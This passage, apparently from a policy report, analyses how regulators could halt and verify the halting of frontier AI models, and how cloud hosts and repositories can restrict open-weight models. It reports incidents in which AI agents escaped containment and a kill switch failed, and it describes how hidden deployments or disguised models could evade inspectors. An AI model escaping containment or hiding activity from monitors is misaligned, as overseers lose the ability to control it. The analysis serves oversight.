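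All four routes concern AI systems, whereas the systemic-risk duties and the Commission's powers under Article 93 concern general-purpose models. One argument against coverage is that the Act applies to such models only when a provider places them on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments kept this wording. Pistillo replies that Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The San Francisco company did this when it connected the model to its code and chips.

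The same recital, however, exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, but it could determine whether the Act covers the model in the example. A model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot is probably essential to a product. If the model only checked the engineers' work, the company would have a better case for exemption. In its FAQ, the Commission also treats internal use as covered when it is essential to a product or service, but notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

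The company's next defence would be the research exception in Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two kinds of research, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which looks at the scale and purpose of the work. A small model trained with a deliberate flaw to see whether safety tests detect it would be exempt, as would a model built only to study how such models work internally. The San Francisco model would not be exempt, because it improves a commercial chatbot.

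Scale is a doubtful way to distinguish scientific research from product development, as Pistillo admits, since CERN's particle accelerator is enormous but built for research. Purpose isn't always clear either. If the model discovers a better training method, the company can publish it as science and use it in the chatbot the following month.

A last argument against coverage is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a model into service or on the market. Pistillo reads this as protecting the San Francisco company while it trains and tests the model, but not once engineers start using the model for their work. In practice, that use may have no clear start date, because a few engineers may try the model, find it useful and tell their colleagues.

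The example therefore probably falls under the Act, mainly because the Dublin office uses the model. If the company cut off that office completely, the Commission would have to argue that the chatbot the company sells in Europe is itself the internal model's output, which would be a weak argument. A developer could avoid the Act this way while inconveniencing only 30 engineers.

### How the Commission treated the incidents

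The Commission's handling of the 2026 incidents is the first test of these arguments. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the Graz wiki but, according to Cornelißen, would not say when it received the report. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

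OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office used its requests to ask leading providers about security, including whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of. On 9 October the office's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

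By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January, Bloomberg reported. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Officials also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

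Lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies, because the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's incident both happened during testing, which Article 2(8) excludes. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could also argue that Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, although an accidental escape does not fit that description well. If a model in one of the tests was already on the European market, the Commission could instead rely on the provider's duty to manage systemic risk, which covers the model's whole life. That argument looks stronger, but it doesn't apply to a model that nobody outside the company has ever used.

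### The power to order a halt

If the Act does apply, the Commission can inspect an internal model closely. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the weights, entry to the systems that host the model, and every level of access employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors are doing. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

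The Commission's powers to stop a model are less suited to internal use. Article 93 lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these measures are meant for models that have reached a market. A better basis is its power to request that a provider mitigate a risk once an evaluation has raised serious concern. Under that power, it could ask the provider to suspend internal use until the provider has fixed the problem.

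The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must show that the case is urgent, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and that the provider appears to have broken the Act. The regulation's only example of an interim measure is keeping a model off the market. The wording leaves room for other measures, but a provider ordered to stop internal use would challenge the order.

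Signatories to the code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The developer makes that judgement first, so the promise works best when the developer already agrees with the regulator.

California and New York officials can't order a developer to halt a model. New York's legislature passed a version of RAISE in 2025 that barred developers from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. The remaining fines are small for a company with $50 billion in annual sales, which takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

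The federal government has no statute for this purpose either. The June 2026 directive barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models but left its American staff free to use them, so it didn't end internal use. No government is known to have ordered a company to stop all internal use of its own model.

### What a halt consists of

Before anyone stops the model, the company should copy its logs, because shutting down a machine can erase evidence of what it was doing. The logs should record who used the model, for what, on which chips and with which files. If the company deposits a hash of each day's logs with the regulator, the regulator can detect any later change to them.

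Engineers then end every job that has the model loaded, including training runs, tests and automated agents. They must also turn off the software that restarts failed jobs, or the model may be running again within minutes. An inspector can compare the list of ended jobs with the records of the scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips, and ask about every chip that was busy before the halt with work that isn't accounted for.

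The company also revokes access. Digital keys are harder to revoke than passwords because agents and other programs hold their own, and some may hold keys to systems outside the company. An inspector can test a sample of old accounts and keys to see whether they still work.

Finally, the company seals the weights by encrypting them, ideally with two keys, so that neither the company nor the regulator can open them alone. The encryption has to cover checkpoints, backups and compressed copies. Inspectors can check the copies on the list and search the storage logs for others, but they can't prove that nobody took a copy home on a portable drive.

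Some internal uses may have to continue. In August OpenAI gave priority to moving its safety work into more secure environments while many other jobs stayed paused, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A company may also be using a model to defend its network. An order should list each exception and the accounts and machines it covers, because a developer could easily hide ordinary work under an exception for "safety research".

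### Finding a hidden 1%

Suppose a developer with a million chips is ordered to halt a model but secretly keeps it running on 1% of them. That is 10,000 chips, or 1,250 servers with eight chips each. If each server runs one copy of the model and each copy handles 20 tasks at once, the developer still has 25,000 tasks in progress.

Total electricity use would probably not reveal this. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the whole fleet draws 1,400 megawatts and the hidden part draws 14 megawatts. Ordinary changes in customer demand could easily move the total by more than that. Measuring the total would be more useful if the order required the company to idle every chip, but most orders would leave it free to run its other models.

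Random checks work much better. The million chips fill 125,000 servers. If the hidden model runs on 1% of them, an inspector who looks at what randomly chosen servers are running has a 37% chance of missing it after 100 checks and a 5% chance after 300. If the model uses only 1,000 chips, the inspector would need about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance of finding it. If it uses a single server, the inspector would need to check almost 119,000.

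Inspections can therefore catch a hidden deployment large enough to do much of a company's research, but they can't catch a few engineers using one machine. The 300 checks work only if the inspector has a complete list of servers, chooses from it without warning, and can read a server's memory directly instead of relying on a report from the company's own software. The developer might also rent chips elsewhere, so inspectors would need its contracts and invoices, and perhaps cloud companies' customer records.

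A developer ordered to stop using its models internally would have a considerable incentive to cheat. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Halting all internal use of its models would stop most of Anthropic's programming.

### OpenAI's voluntary pauses

OpenAI has halted its own work more than once. On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

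On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached the public internet, and OpenAI stopped the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed a fix and tested the system further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but Condon's account suggests that the wider halt began only around 25 September. An official would want to know exactly when each job ended.

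No authority ordered either pause. OpenAI decided what to stop, wrote the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. The September pause did not cover OpenAI's less capable models, or use of its strongest ones without tools. Outsiders had to rely on the company's account of all this. When asked about AI that week, President Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

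TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch failed in the September incident. By November OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But somebody has to notice the problem before ordering a halt. In August OpenAI was aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. If that is still the target, an agent could continue for half an hour before the halt order.

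The system stops a job's output quickly, but the weights stay in place and engineers can restart the job. To make the halt last, officials still need the inspections and the seal on the weights.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best outside view of internal models in 2026 came from METR, after Anthropic voluntarily gave it access to company data. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human wishes was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But it found Anthropic's report far from adequate to rule out the problem confidently. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR had the impression that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

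In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

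Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research would interest competitors. But anyone who relied on the public documents would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and the pace. The Californian summaries could have the same weakness, because the company chooses what goes into them. Regulators need to be able to see what METR saw without the company's consent, with a duty to keep it secret.

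### The NSA's request

In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

On 5 December the companies replied in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), saying they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and nothing in the reported request obliged them to. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the work continued.

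The NSA wanted to stop research on one subject, which is harder to verify than stopping a model because the same weights on the same chips can work on both cryptography and a billing system. An inspector would have to read the logs of what staff and agents asked the model to do, and could still miss relevant work because some requests for mathematics useful in cryptography don't mention cryptography.

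The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research at all. She argued for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The substitution problem therefore applies to knowledge too. If a rival is likely to find the same weakness within months, a pause helps only if people use it to replace the vulnerable codes, which also requires cryptographers.

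### Proposals in Congress

On 4 December, three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were pending in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would help with a model used only inside the company that built it.

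Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. That requirement alone gives a company no reason to disclose a model it plans to use only internally. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator might be able to examine an internal model but have no clear rule to judge it by.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, deals with internal use most directly. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. An evaluator inside the company can notice a new model before anyone reports it. Liability would give the company a financial reason to contain its agents even when no official is watching. But most of the draft's measures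 would take 18 months to start, and by then, at METR's doubling time, models would be handling tasks about 32 times as long as they do now.

Evaluators inside companies would know secrets that competitors and foreign spies want. The companies could also offer them much higher salaries, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a company may be slow to recommend halting its best model. The EU's implementing regulation partly addresses this conflict of interest by requiring the Commission, when it appoints an outside expert, to consider the expert's contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. A similar rule for jobs taken afterwards would help, though it would also make evaluators harder to recruit.

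In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators in laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic could afford the compliance costs more easily than a newcomer could, but the plan is meant for frontier laboratories, and few newcomers can pay for a frontier model.

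The waiting period is the plan's most useful idea for internal models, because it would give evaluators time to test a model before its successor depended on it. It would also be the hardest part to enforce, because engineers could presumably use the new model for other work during the wait. Inspectors would face the same difficulty as the NSA and would have to judge from the logs whether a piece of code was for a customer's website or for the next training run.

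### Protecting people who report

Employees will often know about a breach before any inspector does. California requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. Kwon and Casper point out that this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that RAISE has no equivalent. An engineer who keeps the data centre running is the person most likely to notice a forbidden job on 1,250 servers, but may not be protected. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it offers little protection to someone whose employer is in San Francisco.

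A broader law could protect anyone who works for a frontier developer or its suppliers, including contractors. It would bring in more mistaken reports, and perhaps some from rivals or employees with a grudge. Officials would need technical staff who could tell quickly whether a suspicious job broke the order, and access to the company's logs before anyone could change them.

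## Cloud hosts and model repositories

Someone who downloads an open-weight model no longer depends on its developer, but still needs a computer that can run it. For the largest models this usually means renting machines from a cloud host, which a government can order to refuse. Smaller models can run on a laptop, without a cloud host. How much a government can achieve through cloud hosts therefore depends on the size of the model and on how soon smaller models can match larger ones.

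### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often publish weights at 16 or 8 bits, and anyone can round them to 4 bits, usually with only a small loss of quality. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits but only 15 at 4 bits, which fits on a good laptop. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits, which normally requires a data-centre server.

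The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. The table adds roughly 20% for this, but long documents and many simultaneous users require more. The rent is set at $4 an hour, about what smaller cloud companies charged in 2025, for each Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. The trillion-parameter example is Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral published in October 2026, as The Next Web reported.

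| Model | Weights | With 20% added | Smallest practical machine | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 15 GB | 18 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory | None |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as published | About 60 GB | 72 GB | One H200, or a laptop with 128 GB | $4 |
| Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits | 500 GB | 600 GB | One server with eight H200s | $32 |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 TB | 1.87 TB | Two servers with eight H200s each | $64 |

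For any other model, such as K3's successor K3.1 Pro, an official can add up the file sizes on the download page. A company serving many customers at once needs far more machines than the minimum.

Renting enough chips to run Kimi K3 would cost about $3,000 for a weekend or about $46,000 for a month. A criminal gang that has collected one ransom can afford that, so the price offers no protection. Renting does help the state, because the gang has to deal with a company that could find out who its customers are.

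Many recent large models can also run, more slowly, from ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on specialised chips. This is possible because they use only a fraction of their weights for each word. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, published a parts list for a $6,000 computer that ran DeepSeek's R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. It produced six to eight tokens (pieces of words) a second. That is enough for one person willing to wait, but far too slow for a business with thousands of customers or an attacker who wants hundreds of agents working at once.

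### From the server to the laptop

The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models running on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models to do well on benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. If the estimate still holds, models that run on a gaming computer will match Fable 5, released in June 2026, between December 2026 and June 2027.

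Compared with the six-month lag that CEPS estimated for open-weight models of any size, these figures suggest that control over hosts gives a government between zero and six extra months to prepare.

Some abilities need little memory from the start. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model on biological-weapons knowledge, runs on one rented chip or an expensive laptop. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, outside any monitoring by a cloud host.

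Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the very largest models still take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. Staff of Z.ai helped write the framework, and the company has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes such models, but the memory figures support it. Those figures also mean that the groups hosts could most usefully stop are the ones best able to buy their own servers.

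### What a host can see

Many cloud hosts offer a catalogue of models and charge customers for the text they send and receive. The host loads the weights itself, so it knows which models it runs and can remove one within hours of an order. Even if someone has stripped the safeguards out of a model's weights, the host can screen requests and answers with classifiers, as Anthropic does for its own models.

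Hosts also rent out bare machines, on which customers install whatever they like. The host then knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but usually not which model is running. It could search customers' disks for the hash of a banned file, but customers can defeat the search by encrypting their disks. Some hosts sell "confidential computing", in which the chip encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Banks and hospitals buy this to protect their records, and it would hide a banned model equally well.

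An order to refuse a named model works well for model catalogues. A host that rents out bare machines can ban the model in its contracts and act on tips, but it can't honestly certify that no customer is running it.

### Identifying customers and reporting large jobs

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud hosts to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Hosts would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and certify their procedures to the department every year. The department could also have restricted or banned accounts held by particular foreigners or opened from particular countries. Separately, hosts would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

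The comment period closed in April 2024, and Commerce is not known to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that called for the training reports. The identification duty is based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still revive it.

The proposal would have done little to stop people from running a downloaded model, because the reports covered only training. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would occupy roughly 32,000 H200s for 90 days, which a host would almost certainly notice. Running Kimi K3 takes 16 chips and looks like thousands of other rentals. A reporting threshold low enough to catch it would overwhelm officials with reports about drug research and film animation.

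Identity checks are more useful, because they give investigators a name to start from after an attack. But criminals will use stolen documents or a front company registered in Delaware, which would not count as a foreign customer. Officials can test the checks by trying to open accounts with false papers and by looking for accounts that share a payment card or internet address under different names. If a large host reports no refused applications in a year, its checks are probably weak.

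In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a lighter proposal, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud hosts voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. This might help a host that already suspects misuse but worries about breaching a customer's confidence. It would not give hosts a reason to look for misuse if they prefer not to know about it.

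### The Remote Access Security Act

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but generally do not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips over the internet. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, does not consider cloud services to be exports. Data-centre operators in parts of South-East Asia and the Middle East have built businesses on this gap, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

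The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote use. It would apply when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, and when someone knows this is happening or is negligent in not knowing. A host could therefore not avoid the licence requirement by ignoring obvious signs. The act would not restrict anybody until BIS wrote rules specifying the chips, countries, users and purposes covered.

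The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The month before, Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version, which was still waiting for a vote at the end of July. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, supports the bill but finds the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them includes language, backed by McCormick, targeting Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. That language was not law as of 4 December.

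The great advantage of this approach is its reach abroad. American export rules can apply to an American-designed chip in a Malaysian data centre, whoever owns the building, so BIS could threaten a foreign host that would ignore an ordinary order from Washington. The disadvantage is that the bill controls who may use a chip, so a rule against Chinese customers would leave a company in Ohio free to run Kimi K3. BIS could instead require a licence for any foreign person who rents chips to run a listed model, but hosts that rent out bare machines would have trouble enforcing that requirement.

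Hosts would also have to know which of their users are foreign, the same problem that shut Fable 5 down for everyone.

### Making hosts answer for a model's security

In 2025 the White House discussed a less direct way to discourage the use of Chinese models: an executive order that would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) revealed the proposed order in July 2026, along with draft Commerce rules that would have used supply-chain powers against Chinese open-weight models. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked both. Some of those officials have since left, and the release of Kimi K3 has revived interest in restrictions.

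The August framework for reviewing frontier models did not settle the matter. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that restrictions on Chinese models were being negotiated separately, in talks over access and government purchasing. No liability rule for hosts was in force by early December.

Such a rule could work almost like a ban. Suppose a host makes a profit of $400,000 a year from a Chinese model. If the annual chance of a $50 million breach is 1%, the expected liability is $500,000 a year, and a sensible host drops the model. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected liability is $50,000, and the host keeps the model. But nobody knows how to measure the chance that a model contains a hidden backdoor, so insurers would probably charge for the worst case. A guarantee of security would be even harder to give, because no test can show that a model has no backdoors.

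Liability would at least give hosts a reason to test models and watch for attacks. It would also favour the largest companies, since Amazon can absorb a $50 million loss that a start-up could not. It would apply only to hosting, so a bank that moved a model from a cloud catalogue to its own servers would escape the rule and lose any monitoring by the host.

A narrower duty would suit the danger better. The state could let hosts offer a powerful open-weight model if they screen for specified harms, keep logs for a set period and suspend customers who try to build weapons or break into networks. This would restore much of the control that the developer gave up by publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues note that the host of a proprietary model can apply a fix for everyone at once, while a fix to open weights reaches only those who choose to install it. But a host that serves an open-weight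 model to 10,000 customers can also apply a fix for all of them. Officials could check compliance by sending prohibited requests from test accounts.

### What the law asks of repositories

Repositories don't run most of the models they store, so the duties that suit them concern files. In the EU these duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act, the general law on online intermediaries. A repository must accept reports of illegal content, decide on them, and tell the uploader why if it removes a file. It is not liable for an illegal file it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it receives a clear notice and doesn't act quickly.

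National authorities may also send the repository orders. The act requires the repository to tell the authority how it responded, but the power to compel removal has to come from another law. The AI Act is a doubtful source of that power. A withdrawal under Article 93 binds the developer, and a volunteer who reposts the weights as a hobby may not be breaking the AI Act. The repository could then reply that the copy isn't illegal. European officials who want copies removed should identify the law that each copy breaks before they send a notice.

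EU law also prohibits governments from making intermediaries monitor everything their users upload. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a court may order a site to remove posts identical to one it has found illegal, and equivalent ones if the site doesn't have to judge them for itself. That ruling clearly covers a search for a banned file's hash, but probably not a search for derivatives, because somebody has to decide whether a retrained model is still the same model.

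*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) concludes that the Act "barely contemplates" cloud and model platforms, although these could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. The Act's duties for distributors cover AI systems, so a site that hosts only models, not complete systems, falls outside them. The paper proposes that every business between developer and user share the information that others need to deal with an incident. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, and a flexible duty to share information would suit both companies better than a duty to refuse models. Sharing information is still a reasonable minimum, because a repository's operator may be the first to notice that thousands of people are downloading a model with its safeguards removed.

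American repositories have fewer duties. Federal law largely protects websites from civil claims over what their users upload, with exceptions that include copyright. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. This requirement does not apply to the models that produce the images.

### Gated downloads and provenance records

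A gated download makes people identify themselves before they get the file. Hugging Face already lets uploaders require contact details and approve each request by hand. A state could mandate gating for the most capable models, which would create a record of who downloaded them. Open-weight models normally lack such a record.

Gated access fails when one approved person shares the file, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. If each recipient has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, a model with 200 approved recipients has an 18% chance of a leak, and one with 5,000 has a chance above 99%. Gating can therefore protect a model shared with a few laboratories, but not one that many start-ups want. The repository could give each recipient a slightly altered copy, so that a leaked file could be traced to its recipient. That would deter careless recipients, but two recipients could compare their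 copies, find the differences and obscure them.

Provenance records list the model from which each new one was made. When officials order a model withdrawn, these records would help them find its derivatives, but most uploaders are not currently required to fill them in. EU rules don't close this gap because, under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safeguards. To be useful, provenance records would have to cover changes that small.

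Repositories could also compare the weights of new uploads with those of withdrawn models, but people would need to review the results. Suppose a repository of two million models contains 500 disguised copies of a banned one. A test that catches 90% of the copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other models would flag 450 copies and about 2,000 legitimate models. Fewer than one in five flagged models would be copies, so deleting everything the test flagged would destroy a good deal of legitimate work.

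### Four ways around the rules

People who want to keep using a withdrawn model can rename it, move it to a foreign host, buy their own servers or hide it from their cloud provider.

| Way around | Which measures it defeats | How officials could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A renamed derivative | Lists of banned names, hash searches | Near-identical answers to a fixed set of questions; model identifiers in the software's traffic |
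| A foreign host | Domestic orders, identity checks and liability | Test purchases; new foreign sellers on sites that compare hosts |
| A company's own servers | Every duty placed on hosts | Purchase records, audits, reports from employees |
| A host that cannot see inside | Orders to refuse named models | Tests of the customer's public product; court orders for the customer's records |

A model derived from another can easily go unnoticed. In March 2026 Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the popular programming tool Cursor, launched a new model under its own brand. A user then found an identifier in the tool's traffic containing the name of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that Anysphere later acknowledged having built its model on an open-weight model from Moonshot.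 Anysphere had broken no rule, but a customer who had promised to avoid Chinese models could have used one for days without knowing.

In the same case, Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, an American host. Fireworks must have known which weights it was running, so it could have cut off Cursor's version as well if a withdrawal order had covered derivatives and gone to the hosts.

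Customers can easily switch to a foreign host. Gomes cites a count of 49 public cloud regions (clusters of data centres) offering AI chips in the United States and China together, and 52 in the rest of the world. American companies own many of the 52 and would have to obey American orders there too. The regions they don't own would probably gain customers. Officials could measure the shift by listing every company that sells access to the model before the order and again a month later. If the American sellers disappear and new ones open in Singapore and Dubai at similar prices, the order has moved the trade abroad.

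Companies with steady demand may prefer their own servers anyway. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, buying two costs about as much as renting servers for Kimi K3 for 13 months, excluding electricity and staff. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* lists private infrastructure as one of the attractions of Chinese open-weight models. Officials can still order such a company to stop, but they must find it first, and they need a rule against using the model as well as one against hosting it.

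### Commercial reach against privacy and research

MacCarthy's proposed ban relies on the state's power over repositories and large cloud companies. He also suggests that both open and closed models should have to meet safety rules to enter the American market, to give Washington something to bargain with abroad. Hosts are much easier to regulate than users. A few dozen letters to hosts could end most catalogue sales of a model in a week, while reaching every business that uses it might take tens of thousands of orders.

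Hosts can remove a model from a catalogue without exposing anyone's data, but requiring them to inspect rented machines would expose hospital records, legal files and unpublished research to the host's staff and to anyone who hacked the host. Many customers chose open weights precisely to keep such data to themselves. Banning confidential computing, which hides customers' data from the host, would make inspection possible but would also weaken protection against the foreign spies the policy is supposed to stop.

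Some research on how models function and how to make them safer requires direct access to the weights, as Tse and colleagues point out, and a hosted service can't replace that access. Universities often do this work on rented chips, sometimes for a few hours at a time. Identity checks would be a small burden for them, since a university can register once for all its staff. A ban on running a model would stop this research unless the ban included an exception. The exception would matter most for the most dangerous models, because they most need study.

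Gomes expects more people to remain visible to auditors if governments combine restrictions with subsidised, monitored cloud services. This fits the economics of the largest models, because a legitimate user who can get Kimi K3 from a supervised host for a few dollars has little reason to spend $600,000 on servers. Fewer people would then buy such servers, and those who did would be easier to investigate.

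The most defensible rules for hosts would therefore begin with the models in their catalogues, because hosts already know they are running those. Identity checks could apply to anyone who rents enough chip memory for the largest models, perhaps 500 gigabytes or more, which would exempt students who rent a single chip. Evaders would compress a trillion-parameter model to 2 bits per parameter, which shrinks it to 250 gigabytes but makes it noticeably worse. The threshold would need regular review, because the models small enough to fall below it become more capable with each generation.

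## App stores, network blocks and payments

Most people who use an AI model never handle its weights. They open an app, visit a website or pay for a subscription, so they depend on an app store, an internet provider and perhaps a payment firm. A government can order any of these companies to cut people off from the service, but this doesn't delete the weights.

### How each measure works

| Measure | Who receives the order | Usual speed | What users notice | What still works |
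|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from app stores | Apple and Google | Hours or days, once they agree | The app is missing or marked as unavailable | Installed copies and the website |
| Blocking by the service itself | The developer | Hours | A refusal at the login page | Other companies' services that run the same model |
| Network block | Every internet provider in the country | About a day for large providers | A page that doesn't load, or an official notice | Other sites that offer the model |
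| Payment cut-off | Card networks, payment processors and banks | Days or weeks | A declined card | Free use |

Apple and Google keep a separate list of apps for each country, so a removal in Germany has no effect in Austria. People who already have the app stop getting updates, but their copy may keep working for months, until the developer changes something the old version can't handle.

Internet providers can block a site in two main ways. They can refuse to look up the numerical address behind its name, or drop all traffic to that address. The second method can also cut off unrelated sites at the same address. Blocking too much is a particular danger when providers have to act quickly. Italy's anti-piracy system gives them 30 minutes, and in October 2024 it blocked part of Google Drive for several hours. Determined users can evade either kind of block.

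A network block can change a company's behaviour. In August 2024 a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block the social network X, which had refused to suspend certain accounts and had closed its Brazilian office. X then appointed a legal representative, suspended the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines. The court let it return on 8 October, after 39 days. X had more than 20 million users in Brazil, and a company with few users there would have had less reason to comply.

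### DeepSeek's app in three countries

In 2025 Italy, South Korea and Germany each tried to restrict DeepSeek's chatbot app. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company how it handled personal data. By the next day the app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and Apple's showed the notice "not available in your country or region", according to Italianismo's *DeepSeek disappears from app stores in Italy*. DeepSeek told the Garante that it had removed the app itself. ThePrint reports that the authority's head, Pasquale Stanzione, could not say whether the inquiry was the reason.

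On 30 January 2025, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that when officials checked the service that day, the app was gone from both stores and the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it, but the website and existing accounts still worked. The order was therefore aimed at a part of the service that app stores do not control.

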